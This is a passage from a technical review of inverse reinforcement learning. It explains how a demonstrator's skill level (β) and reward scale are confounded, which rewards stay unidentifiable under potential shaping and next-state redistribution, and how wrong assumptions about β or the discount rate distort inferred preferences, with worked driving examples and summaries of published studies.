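The researchers also varied the assumed length of θ from a tenth to ten times its true value. The estimated direction of θ stayed accurate, but the estimate of 1/β grew in proportion to the assumed length, so an observer who assumes double the true length infers half the true skill. They prove that the errors in both estimates shrink with the square root of the number of observations, but this result applies only when the assumed length is correct.

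### Estimating preferences and skill together

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use a fixed length when a robot estimates a person's skill by watching them. The estimate is meant to let the robot offer novices more help and treat their demonstrations with more caution. The method is Bayesian and uses the maximum causal entropy model as its likelihood, so it produces a joint posterior over preferences and β.

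In their simulations, a person steers a robot across a grid to a goal. The person's preferences are five weights, on path length, preferred roads, areas to avoid, slow zones and busy zones. The researchers considered only non-negative weights that add up to 1. They combined 5, 10, 15 or 20 of these weight vectors with six skill levels, corresponding to β values of 100 and 11 (high skill), 2 and 1 (medium), and 0.2 and 0.1 (low).

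They ran 300 simulations, five for each combination of five random environments, four sizes of the candidate set and the three skill groups. Each simulation had 20 journeys to the same goal from random starting points. The true preferences and skill were among the candidates. They compared joint inference with fixing the preferences at a wrong vector and with fixing β at a value from the wrong skill group.

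Joint inference estimated skill more accurately than the method given the wrong preferences, especially for demonstrators of high or medium skill. It also estimated preferences more accurately than the method given the wrong β. Using the wrong β made regret, the difference between the soft values under the true and inferred preferences, about 100 times as large. Joint inference usually identified the right skill group within five journeys, but needed about 15 to estimate preferences well.

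The method could not separate the two lowest skill levels after 20 journeys. The researchers suspected that it needed more data, and the estimates improved when they ran 100 further simulations with up to 40 journeys. This fits the softmax rule. When two actions differ in value by 1, a demonstrator with β = 0.2 chooses the better one 55% of the time and one with β = 0.1 chooses it 52.5% of the time. It takes about 2,400 such choices to favour the true level by 20 to 1, on average, compared with about 45 to separate β = 2 from β = 1.

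If the preference vectors could have had different lengths, the scale confound would have made the two skill levels impossible to separate. A demonstrator with β = 0.1 and weights adding up to 2 behaves exactly like one with β = 0.2 and the same weights halved. If both had been candidates with equal prior probability, the observer could not have told them apart after 40 journeys or 40,000. The absolute scale of the skill estimates therefore comes entirely from the norm constraint, and the data determine the rest.

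The constraint may also have made a wrong β look more harmful. Suppose a driver with β = 2 faces two decisions, in which the better options are worth 0.7 and 0.3 more than the alternatives. An observer who wrongly assumes β = 1 but leaves the length free will infer differences of 1.4 and 0.6, which have the correct ratio. If the differences must add up to 1, the best fit is 0.84 and 0.16, so the first decision appears about five times as important as the second when it is really 2.3 times as important. Because the fit can't change the length to compensate for the wrong β, it changes the direction instead. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues fixed both β and the length, whereas Virk and colleagues fixed only β and found errors mostly of scale.

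The researchers also made both comparisons with assumptions they knew to be wrong. The results show that joint inference beats a bad guess, but they did not compare it with a method that was given the true β. That comparison would have shown how much accuracy the observer loses by estimating β.

When the true preferences and skill were not among the candidates, the average error in 1/β tripled and regret was about six times as large. To avoid relying on a short list, the researchers adapted Ramachandran and Amir's sampler to search continuous ranges of weights and skill. In 100 test cases outside the list, with 40 journeys each, the list-based method's error in 1/β was about 1.5 times that of the continuous method, and its regret was about 2.5 times as large. The similarity between true and inferred preferences barely differed, at 0.88 and 0.90, but that measure ignores the lengths of the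 preference vectors and compares only their directions.

The continuous method allows any vector of weights whose sum is at or below a chosen limit. This constraint alone does not fix the scale, because halving the weights and doubling β keeps their sum within the limit and predicts the same journeys. The prior on 1/β is a normal distribution centred on 5, the unskilled end of the range (0.01 to 5) from which the researchers drew the true values. It therefore favours a low β and correspondingly large weights, up to the limit. The estimates of skill thus depend on both the limit and the prior, though they are still better than those from the short list.

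Finally, the researchers applied the list-based method to the recordings of people steering a robot through a simulated warehouse. Eight people took part, but one recording was missing and another had several gaps, which left six. Each recording was a single run on a map with 4,646 states. The researchers considered 19 preference vectors and five skill levels, and the weights again had to add up to 1. The table converts their estimates of 1/β to β.

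| User | β | Weights on short path, restricted areas, preferred roads | Steps | Moves against road direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 3.6 | 0.64, 0.36, 0 | 148 | 3 |
| 02 | 3.3 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 130 | 15 |
| 06 | 3.3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 162 | 23 |
| 07 | 1.1 | 0.67, 0.06, 0.27 | 132 | 15 |
| 05 | 1.0 | 0.66, 0, 0.34 | 168 | 36 |
| 08 | 1.0 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 176 | 40 |

The two users with the lowest β took the longest paths and made the most moves against the road direction, which makes the estimates plausible. Users 02 and 07 performed almost identically, but their estimated skill differs threefold. This is because the method inferred different preferences for them and could not distinguish between two explanations for user 07.

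The users' true preferences are unknown, so the researchers checked the results by planning a nearly optimal path for each user from the inferred weights. The planned paths took 110 to 132 steps, and each was shorter than the user's own. For four of the six users, the planned path also made fewer moves against the road direction. The exceptions were users 01 and 06, whose inferred weight on preferred roads was zero.

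This check can support the ratios between the weights but not the estimates of β, because an almost perfect planner would take essentially the same path if all the weights were a third as large. The researchers say that only the relative levels of skill matter in this test, but even those depend on the norm constraint. User 08's estimated β is less than a third of user 02's, but the same recordings would also fit two equally skilled people if user 08 cared less than a third as much about the whole exercise.

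## How much of the reward stays undetermined when skill is known

If the observer has measured β, perhaps with the paid quiz, and the behavioural model is right, the scale of the reward is fixed. But many different rewards still give the same predictions, so even unlimited data cannot determine which is correct.

### Two rewards for the same driver

The last column of this table describes a driver who hates the highway but enjoys driving straight on from the junction.

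| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Highway | −1 | −2.8 |
| Home | River road | −2 | −2 |
| Junction | Straight on | −1 | 1 |
| Junction | Through the town centre | −3 | −1 |
| Riverside | Straight on | −1 | −1 |

With γ = 0.9, the highway is worth −2.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −1.9 under the shaped reward and the river road is worth −2.9, both the same as before. Going straight on is still worth 2 more than the town centre. A Boltzmann driver with β = 1 therefore takes the highway on 73% of mornings under either reward. In the causal entropy model, the junction's soft value rises by exactly 2, but the highway's lower reward cancels the increase, so the driver still takes the highway on 75% of mornings.

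The change is an example of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state, with zero at the end of the trip, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for each step. Here Φ is −2 at the junction and zero elsewhere. When the discounted additions are summed along any path, everything cancels except −Φ(starting state). The driver can't change that term, so the differences in total reward between routes stay the same.

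When an action can have several outcomes, the observer can also move reward between them without changing the average, which is called next-state redistribution. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example. Under one reward function, an action earns 1 if it leads to one state and 0.5 if it leads to another, and a second function swaps the two amounts. If the outcomes are equally likely, both functions average 0.75. The demonstrator's action values depend only on this average, so the demonstrator's choices can't show which function is correct.

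In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that, for a known β, Boltzmann and causal entropy policies each determine the reward up to exactly two changes, potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Redistribution includes giving an arbitrary reward to a transition that never happens. Skalse and Abate point out that earlier analyses missed this part of the ambiguity because they let the reward depend only on the state, or on the state and action.

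### Why one number per state stays free

For the causal entropy model, the proof starts from the formula for the policy, π(a | s) = exp(β[Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)]). Taking logarithms, writing out Q_soft and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the average reward for the action. The observer knows β, the policy and the transition probabilities, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that any V will do. Choose one, and define r by the formula. The smoothed maximum of r + γE[V(s′)] over the actions is then

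(1/β) log Σ_a π(a | s) exp(βV(s)) = V(s),

because the probabilities add up to one. So the chosen V solves the soft Bellman equations for r. These have only one solution when γ is below 1, which makes V the true soft value function and π the resulting policy. Two choices, V₁ and V₂, give rewards that differ by potential shaping with Φ = V₁ − V₂.

Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk average rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent facts about the rewards, which leaves n numbers free. The driver's table has five rewards. Behaviour gives one fact at home, one at the junction and none at the riverside, where there is only one action, so three numbers stay free, one for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also credits this theorem to Magnac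 and Thesmar, who published it in economics in 2002.

A similar argument works for the Boltzmann model. The best action in a state has value V(s), so the formula uses log π(a | s) minus the largest log probability in that state, instead of log π(a | s) alone. For the same policy, the two models therefore leave the same number of free choices but generally give different rewards, as at the fork with five worthless actions.

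### What mistakes reveal

A flawless driver who always takes the highway and goes straight on leaves a much larger set of rewards. According to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, a reward fits optimal behaviour if there is some function Ψ of the state for which

E[ r + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. The inequality requires the other actions to fall short but doesn't limit how far. If the rest of the original table is correct, the reward for the town centre could be −1.01 or −1,000. A Boltzmann driver with β = 1 turns into town on 12% of visits to the junction, and this tells the observer that the turn is worse by ln(0.88/0.12), or 2.

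An imperfect demonstrator's choices thus show how much better one action is than another, whereas a perfect demonstrator's show only which is best. The amount matters when a planner has to weigh risks. Suppose new roadworks force one highway trip in ten through the town centre. The highway is still the better road if going through the centre lowers the reward by 3, but it is much worse if the reward drops by 1,000.

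Imperfect drivers also give the observer data from more of the map, because under both softmax models they eventually visit every state they can reach. A flawless driver never takes the river road. If that road led to a whole district, the observer would learn from the highway trips only that nothing in the district is good enough to justify taking it.

Errors also provide information about the reward when people compare recordings of behaviour instead of acting themselves. If judges compare all possible path fragments and make Boltzmann errors with a known β, their choices determine the reward for every possible transition. If they never err, their choices reveal only the order of the fragments.

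All of this depends on errors following the assumed rule. Suppose a driver misreads the signs on 12% of visits to the junction, whatever is at stake. The observer would infer that the turn into town is worse by 2, whether it made no difference to the driver or was a disaster. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise do not reveal the size of differences in this way.

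### How many choices it takes

With a limited record, too much skill is a problem because mistakes become rare. Let p be the probability of choosing the better road and d the difference in value. When β is known, each choice provides an amount of information about d equal to

β² p(1 − p).

This is the Fisher information, whose inverse, divided by the number of choices, approximates the squared standard error of the estimate. The factor β² rises with skill because a skilled driver's log-odds respond more strongly to d. The factor p(1 − p) falls towards zero as mistakes disappear. For a difference of 1:

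| β | Good choices | Information per choice | Choices for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

A reward difference of 1 is easiest to measure near β = 2.4. (The last row is only a rough guide, since 22,000 choices at β = 10 would contain about one mistake.) Other differences d are easiest to measure when βd is about 2.4, so a difference of 0.1 is easiest to measure near β = 24. This means no single level of skill is best for every decision in a task. But an observer who only wants to know which road is better should always prefer more skill. If the roads are known to differ by 1, a single choice at β = 10 gives odds of 22,000 to 1 that the chosen road is the better one.

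In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend this kind of calculation to whole trajectories and rewards with many weights. They prove that the causal entropy method's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. Earlier guarantees for how well such methods fit improved only as 1/√n. They scale the error in each direction by how sharply the method's loss curves there. If transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, the squared error for m weights is about m/(βn), and no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. For a single choice between two roads, their formula reduces to the one above.

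The directions with zero curvature are exactly those along which no amount of data can determine the reward, such as potential shaping. Where the curvature is small but not zero, the data can determine the reward in principle, but this might take thousands of demonstrations, as at β = 10.

Matching average features and maximising the likelihood of the actions give the same answer with unlimited data, but they can differ on a finite sample if the environment's transitions are random. Matching averages is then still a convex problem, so any local optimum is a global one, but it may use the data less efficiently. Maximising the likelihood is generally not convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both efficient with data and practical to compute.

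### The same ambiguity in a posterior and a point estimate

The posterior stays spread over the rewards that fit the data equally well, and the prior sets the shape of that spread. Suppose a Boltzmann observer knows β, has unlimited data on the driver, and began with independent normal priors on the five rewards, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The data narrow the observer's 95% range for the highway's reward from between −3.9 and 3.9 to between −3.2 and 3.3. The observer learns that the highway is better than the river road by exactly 1 once the rest of the trip is included, but learns little about the highway's own reward.

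A point estimate hides this. The peak of the same posterior has these rewards:

| Action | True reward | Point estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | −1 | 0.03 |
| River road | −2 | −0.03 |
| Straight on from the junction | −1 | 1.01 |
| Through the town centre | −3 | −0.99 |
| Straight on from the riverside | −1 | −0.03 |

The estimate attributes the driver's preference for the highway almost entirely to a reward for going straight on at the junction. The behaviour doesn't support this explanation over the true one, and the method selects it only because the prior favours small rewards. With a uniform prior, the posterior would have no single peak, and the estimate could depend on where the fitting procedure started.

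Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers have no general agreement on which of the consistent rewards to choose. Using a posterior avoids the choice, but its width is only as reliable as the prior. If the observer had started with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the final range for the highway's reward would have been narrow and excluded the true value.

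### When the roads change

All these rewards lead to the same choices on the original map. If the city closes the road from the riverside and diverts the river road to the junction, the remaining trip is the same by either road, and the driver's true reward still favors the highway by 1. Under the shaped reward, the river road is worth −2 + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1 and the highway −1.9. An observer using the shaped reward would predict the highway on 31% of mornings instead of 73%, and a car that planned with it would take the wrong road every time. With the point estimate, the prediction is a little better, at 52%.

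The shaped reward fails because it gives the river road a fixed number that assumes the old destination. If the observer recorded a separate reward for each destination and shaped them all with the same Φ, the diverted road would get −3.8 instead of −2, and the comparison would come out right. Potential shaping of this kind is harmless on any map with the same γ. But the observer has never seen the river road lead to the junction, so the data don't determine the reward for that route.

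Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's transition probabilities change, next-state redistribution can give the action any expected reward in the new environment without changing behaviour in the old one. Even a tiny change in the probabilities is enough. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, adding 500 to the reward for one and subtracting 500 from the other leaves its expected reward unchanged. If the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the same adjustment raises the action's expected reward by 10.

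A new discount rate can also cause the wrong route to be chosen, because shaping that preserves the driver's preferences at one γ may not preserve them at another. If γ fell to 0.3, the driver would still prefer the highway by 1, but the river road would score 0.2 higher under the shaped reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee transfer to arbitrary new transitions or discount rates, even if the model is correct. Changing only the starting point does not cause this problem.

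These are worst cases, and they require rewards that depend on the next state and can be very large. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) limits the reward to a bounded function of the state and action, and proves that what an observer learns from one demonstrator then carries over to small changes in the transitions. If the city diverted the river road on only one day in a hundred, the shaped reward would misjudge the difference between the roads by 0.018.

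### Restricting the reward

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state narrows the set of possible rewards, but the data can sometimes refute this assumption. Both actions at the junction lead to work, so a driver whose reward depended only on location would choose each half the time, but this driver goes straight 88% of the time. Cao and colleagues give the general test, a set of linear equations that must have a solution if any state-only reward fits the policy.

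Even when the reward does depend only on the state, behaviour may not determine it. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. When transitions are deterministic, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. The states on the driver's map are not all linked. Every trip passes through either the junction or the riverside, so an equal bonus at both would not change the driver's choices.

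Another option is to assume that a few known features make up the reward, which works only if the list of features is complete. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a model of a firm deciding how much to invest. Two environments were not enough to determine the firm's reward without restrictions, but they determined it exactly when the researchers assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment.

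Rewards that change over time are even more ambiguous, because each state can have a different reward at every time step. Shehab and colleagues use sparsity to choose among them, looking for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy before starting another. They prove that it finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. Explanations with fewer changes are easier to interpret, but the demonstrator's goals may have changed more often.

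### Observing more than one environment

An observer who doesn't want to restrict the reward can watch the same driver on a different map. On the diverted map, the driver takes the highway 73% of the time, which rules out the shaped reward. Observing the driver under a second discount rate can serve the same purpose. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments or discount rates determine the reward up to a constant, given full knowledge of both policies and of β. A deadline can also be enough, because choices change as time runs out, provided the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows what the demonstrator gets at the end.

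Rolland and colleagues give an easily checked condition for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". They write the reward formula once for each environment and set the two expressions equal, which gives linear equations for the two unknown value functions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35.

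Part of the reward stays undetermined however many environments the observer sees. If a driver hates rain but cannot affect the weather, a penalty for rainy days lowers the value of every action equally and changes no choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward can never be fully determined when the state includes a variable that, like the weather, evolves independently of everything else. This usually does no harm, because no plan can change such a variable. In a grid world with changing winds, four demonstrators facing different wind patterns left the reward undetermined, but planning with the learned reward still gave the optimal policy under a new pattern. In general, a reward learned in some environments is safe to plan with in a new one exactly when watching a demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

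These conditions assume that the observer knows the policies perfectly, and a matrix that is nearly rank-deficient still passes the rank test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, one of which the demonstrator wants to be in. In one environment the actions have no effect, and in the other, one action has a very small effect in one state. The pair passes the test, but the demonstrator acts almost at random in both environments, so the exact opposite of the true reward fits almost as well. A planner using that opposite reward would avoid the desired state once its actions had a real effect. They propose replacing the test with principal angles, which measure how far apart the ambiguities of two environments are. The smaller the angles, the more accurately the observer has to know the behaviour.

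If the observer can choose the environments, it makes sense to pick informative ones. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first cycles through a fixed list of environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then always requests a demonstration where it would add the most information. When β is known and the reward is linear in known features, the loss from planning with the learned reward falls roughly as 1/n in every listed environment, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations, and the rate does not depend on the length of the list. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. In an environment that is not on the list, the loss may level off above zero, because the best plan there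 can depend on parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal.

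## What happens when the assumed skill is wrong

Researchers often set β by convention, so the value is bound to be wrong for many demonstrators. Results seem to conflict on how much this matters. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β does not change the inferred ranking of policies in either the Boltzmann or the causal entropy model. But in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in experiments that assuming too high a β can make the observer's inferences much worse.

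### When a wrong β does no harm

The theorems assume that the observer has unlimited data and so knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action. The observer then picks a reward that would produce this behaviour under the assumed model. Because of the scale confound, a wrong β only rescales this reward. Rescaling doesn't change which of two policies earns more, and neither does the remaining ambiguity from potential shaping and next-state redistribution. The proof still holds if the true β depends on the reward, so it covers people who choose more carefully when they care more about the whole task.

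β is the only thing the observer can get wrong in this way. For each of the two models, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that any other difference between the assumed and the true behavioural model can change the inferred ranking. An observer who uses one of the models therefore has no guarantee of a correct ranking if the other generated the data, as happened at the fork with five worthless actions.

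An observer who only wants to plan for the demonstrator needs to know which policies are optimal, but doesn't need a full ranking of policies. An observer using the Boltzmann model will infer the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and, in each state, the most frequent actions are exactly the ones with the highest Q*. The errors don't have to follow the softmax rule. The driver who misreads the signs on 12% of visits, however serious the mistake would be, meets this condition. A Boltzmann observer infers that every wrong turn is equally bad and so may rank imperfect drivers wrongly, but a car that planned with the inferred reward would still turn correctly at every junction.

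The causal entropy model has no such simple guarantee. It finds the right optimal policies if the demonstrator behaves as the model would predict for some reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, but Skalse and Abate could not find an intuitive description of the demonstrators who meet this condition. A demonstrator can choose the best action most often and still not meet it. For example, if the road with five options at the fork were better by 1, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 would take it 73% of the time. A causal entropy observer would attribute 1.61 of the road's value to the options and conclude that the road is worse by 0.61.

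### A thousand candidate rewards

Ghosal and colleagues worked with much less data. In their simulations, a person moves through a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles towards a goal in one corner, and moves sometimes fail. A reward assigns a number to each of the four colours, and these numbers form a vector of length 1. The researchers gave the observer 1,000 such vectors as candidates.

The simulated person gave one of three kinds of feedback:

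- a demonstration, which is a walk through the grid
- a comparison, which is a choice between two recorded walks
- an emergency stop, which is a choice of the point at which to halt a robot's planned walk

The observer received five pieces of feedback, calculated the posterior over the 1,000 candidates and planned with the posterior mean. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 means the plan was as good as one made with the true reward, and 1 means it was no better than moving at random.

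One experiment compared an observer who assumed the person's skill β was 1 with one who knew the true β and one who estimated it in a separate calibration phase. In that phase, the simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, and the observer chose the β that made this feedback most probable. The average error was about 0.05 for each kind of feedback, and regret with the estimated β was close to regret with the true one. The observer who assumed β = 1 did much worse when the person was less skilled than assumed, but only slightly worse when the person was more skilled.

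The paper models demonstrations with soft values, but its printed formula gives the entropy bonus a weight of 1, where the model described earlier requires 1/β. The two formulas agree only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, a state with five actions of value zero has a soft value of 16.1 under the correct formula and 1.6 under the printed one. If the simulations used the printed formula, a wrong β would change more than the scale of the inferred reward, even with unlimited data. The discrepancy can't explain the results for comparisons and emergency stops, which don't involve soft values.

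### Why both results can be true

The theorems assume unlimited data, a single β for all the demonstrator's choices, and rewards that can be any size. The experiments with one kind of feedback satisfied only the assumption of a single β.

The earlier example of the driver who may care only about time or may also enjoy the river can show the effect of limited data. One driver in five enjoys the river, and the preferred road is better by 1 under either reward. The observer sees five trips and picks the more probable reward.

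| True β | Assumed β | Chance of picking the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 28% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4% |

An observer who ignored the trips and always picked the time-only reward would be wrong 20% of the time. For an observer who greatly overestimates the driver's skill, watching five trips is therefore worse than watching none. Underestimating the skill also adds errors, but very few. With enough trips, all four observers would find the right reward.

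If the reward has a fixed length, unlimited data no longer protects the observer from a wrong assumption about skill. Suppose a driver with β = 1 faces two decisions equally often. The better option is worth 2 more than the alternative in the first decision and 0.5 more in the second, so the first decision matters four times as much. The log-odds of choosing the better option are therefore 2 and 0.5. The observer knows that the two differences form a vector of length √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06, and looks for the vector of this length that makes the observed choices most probable.

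| Assumed β | Inferred trade-off, any length allowed | Inferred trade-off, length fixed | Predicted good choices with fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 : 1 | 3.2 : 1 | 73% and 58% |
| 1 (correct) | 4 : 1 | 4 : 1 | 88% and 62% |
| 2 | 4 : 1 | 7.3 : 1 | 98% and 64% |

The fixed length, like Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' constraint on the weights, stops the observer from rescaling the reward to compensate for a wrong β. The observer who assumes β = 2 has to predict better choices than the driver makes. Overstating the first difference worsens the fit less than overstating the second, because the softmax curve is already flattening there. The observer who assumes β = 0.5 has to understate both differences, which distorts their ratio less.

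The distorted trade-off matters when the driver has to give up one advantage for another. Suppose a new route loses the advantage in the first decision, worth 2, but gains the advantage in the second, worth 0.5, five times over. The driver would gain 5 × 0.5 − 2 = 0.5 by taking it, but the observer who doubled β would reject it.

This example doesn't contradict the theorems because they apply only when the assumed model can produce the observed behaviour. With β = 2, no reward of length 2.06 leads to good choices 88% and 62% of the time. Other restrictions, such as requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of features with weights of any size, leave the ranking intact even when β is wrong. The fixed length still lets the observer notice the mistake, since the predictions in the last column don't match what the driver does.

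It is just as important that β be the same for both decisions. The same log-odds of 2 and 0.5 could come from a driver who values both decisions at 1 but chooses with β = 2 on familiar roads and β = 0.5 on unfamiliar ones. An observer who assumes a single β, whatever its value, would infer a 4:1 trade-off when the true one is 1:1. The same problem arises when an observer combines the choices of people with unequal skill.

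### Why overestimating skill is usually worse

Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low estimate of β when an accurate one is unavailable, and support this with three propositions. The first is that, if the demonstrator is flawless, the true reward maximises the likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. But the proof leaves out the sum over alternatives in the softmax rule, as Ramachandran and Amir did in 2007, and the proposition fails when the sum is included. A flawless driver in the last example would always choose the better option in both decisions. With a fixed length, the likelihood would then peak where the two decisions matter equally, for any assumed β, although the true trade-off is 4 to 1. The inferred reward would still favour the right option in each decision, so the observer's plan would suffer only if the decisions had to be weighed against each other.

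According to the second proposition, the observer becomes more confident as the assumed β increases. At β = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as β goes to infinity, the observer rules out every reward under which the observed choice was a mistake. The proof compares only these extremes, and confidence can rise and then fall between them. Suppose the observer starts with equal belief in two rewards that both favour the observed choice, one by 1 and the other by 10. The observer's belief in the second reward is 50% at β = 0 and 61% at β = 0.5, then falls back towards 50% as β grows, because a near-perfect demonstrator would make the same choice under either reward.

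The third proposition explains most of the asymmetry. If the demonstrator picks an option that is worse than the best one by Δ under the true reward, the likelihood of the true reward is at most

exp(−βΔ),

where β is the assumed skill. For a mistake that costs 1, this limit is 37% at β = 1, 5% at β = 3 and 0.005% at β = 10. At β = 10, one such mistake can outweigh a lot of evidence for the true reward. An observer who assumes too low a β gives the good choices too little weight, but more of them can make up for that. This only works up to a point, since an observer who assumes β = 0 learns nothing.

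The asymmetry also depends on how one measures the error. When the observer underestimated β, regret stayed low, but the squared distance between the inferred and true reward vectors increased. The researchers explain that different reward vectors can lead to the same behaviour. Underestimating β therefore does less harm to an observer who only wants to plan than to one who wants the reward itself. The QVIRL tests described earlier showed a similar asymmetry.

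### Calibration on biased demonstrators

A calibrated β can also compensate for some errors that don't follow the softmax rule. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three different biases. Myopic people discount later rewards too heavily, people with an extremal bias pay too much attention to the most intense moment of a walk, and optimistic people overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Each simulated person applied the softmax rule with β = 1 to values distorted by their bias.

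For demonstrations, calibration reduced regret under the myopic and extremal biases. With both biases at moderate strength, regret was 0.37 with an assumed β of 1, 0.11 with a calibrated β, and 0.05 for an observer who knew exactly how the person was biased. An assumed β of 1 matched the noise in these people's choices, but it was too high because the biases also made them choose worse. With myopic demonstrators, assuming β = 0.5 narrowed the gap between the uncalibrated and calibrated observers, and assuming β = 5 widened it. Calibration also helped in a simulated car on a three-lane road. For myopic people, it substantially improved inference from comparisons, but the improvement for emergency stops was small and not significant.

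Calibration did not help with optimistic people, because the best-fitting β varied so much between rewards that an estimate from four known rewards was a poor guide to a fifth. Under very strong optimism or pessimism, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally badly. Under severe myopia (γ = 0.1), the softmax model fitted the behaviour well and the best-fitting β hardly varied, but many candidate rewards fitted equally well. A good fit and a stable β therefore don't guarantee that the observer can find the reward.

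The researchers also tested seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, which the screen displayed. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. The grid moved at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit. For each reward, the researchers estimated β from the person's feedback on the other four, then tried to infer that reward.

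| Feedback | Calibrated β compared with β = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Observer chooses which to request | Much lower regret | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so β = 1 was probably too low for them, but using it did little harm. The study is small, and its error bars treat 35 trials from seven people as independent. Like the driver's paid quiz, the study assumes that people are as skilled at pursuing their own goals as at pursuing a reward they are given. Ghosal and colleagues say that estimating β without such a calibration task remains an open problem.

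### When the observer chooses what to ask

The improvement in the last row of the table is large because β affects both how the observer interprets an answer and which question the observer asks. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback from skilled people, but comparisons were more informative from unskilled ones. In a demonstration, the person chooses from every possible walk, and an unskilled person will often choose one that reveals little about the reward. A comparison can offer two walks that differ in exactly the respect the observer wants to know about.

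In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. Using the correct values to choose the questions made a large difference, because an observer who assumes β = 1 for everything underestimates how reliable the comparisons are and so neglects the best source of information. In another simulation, the observer assumed β = 10 for everything, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. Using the correct values was then more important for interpreting the answers than for choosing the questions.

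Rescaling the reward can't correct errors of this kind. In the first simulation, an observer who assumed β = 1 throughout would infer from the demonstrations that the reward is a tenth of its true size and from the comparisons that it is ten times its true size, so no single reward can fit both.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

The guarantee for β does not extend to γ or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure errors with a STARC metric. They replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, scale the result to length 1, and take half the distance between the two vectors. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and unrelated rewards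 are about 0.5 apart. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss of reward from optimising one reward instead of the other.

By this measure, assuming a β ten times too high causes no error if the theorems' other conditions hold. But Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in γ, however small, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The result holds for every behavioural model that is unaffected by potential shaping, including both softmax models, in every environment where actions can affect what happens next.

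The cause is again that shaping that is harmless at one γ can change preferences at another. Suppose a driver with γ = 0.89 values one road 1 more than another, and the first road leads to a stretch with no decisions to make. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 could explain this with a reward of 0.1 for taking the road and 1 for the stretch after it, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. At the driver's true γ, these rewards are worth 0.99, so the error is negligible. But rewards of −179 for the road and 200 for the stretch also fit, because −179 + 0.9 × 200 = 1. At the true γ, they are worth −1, which reverses the preference.

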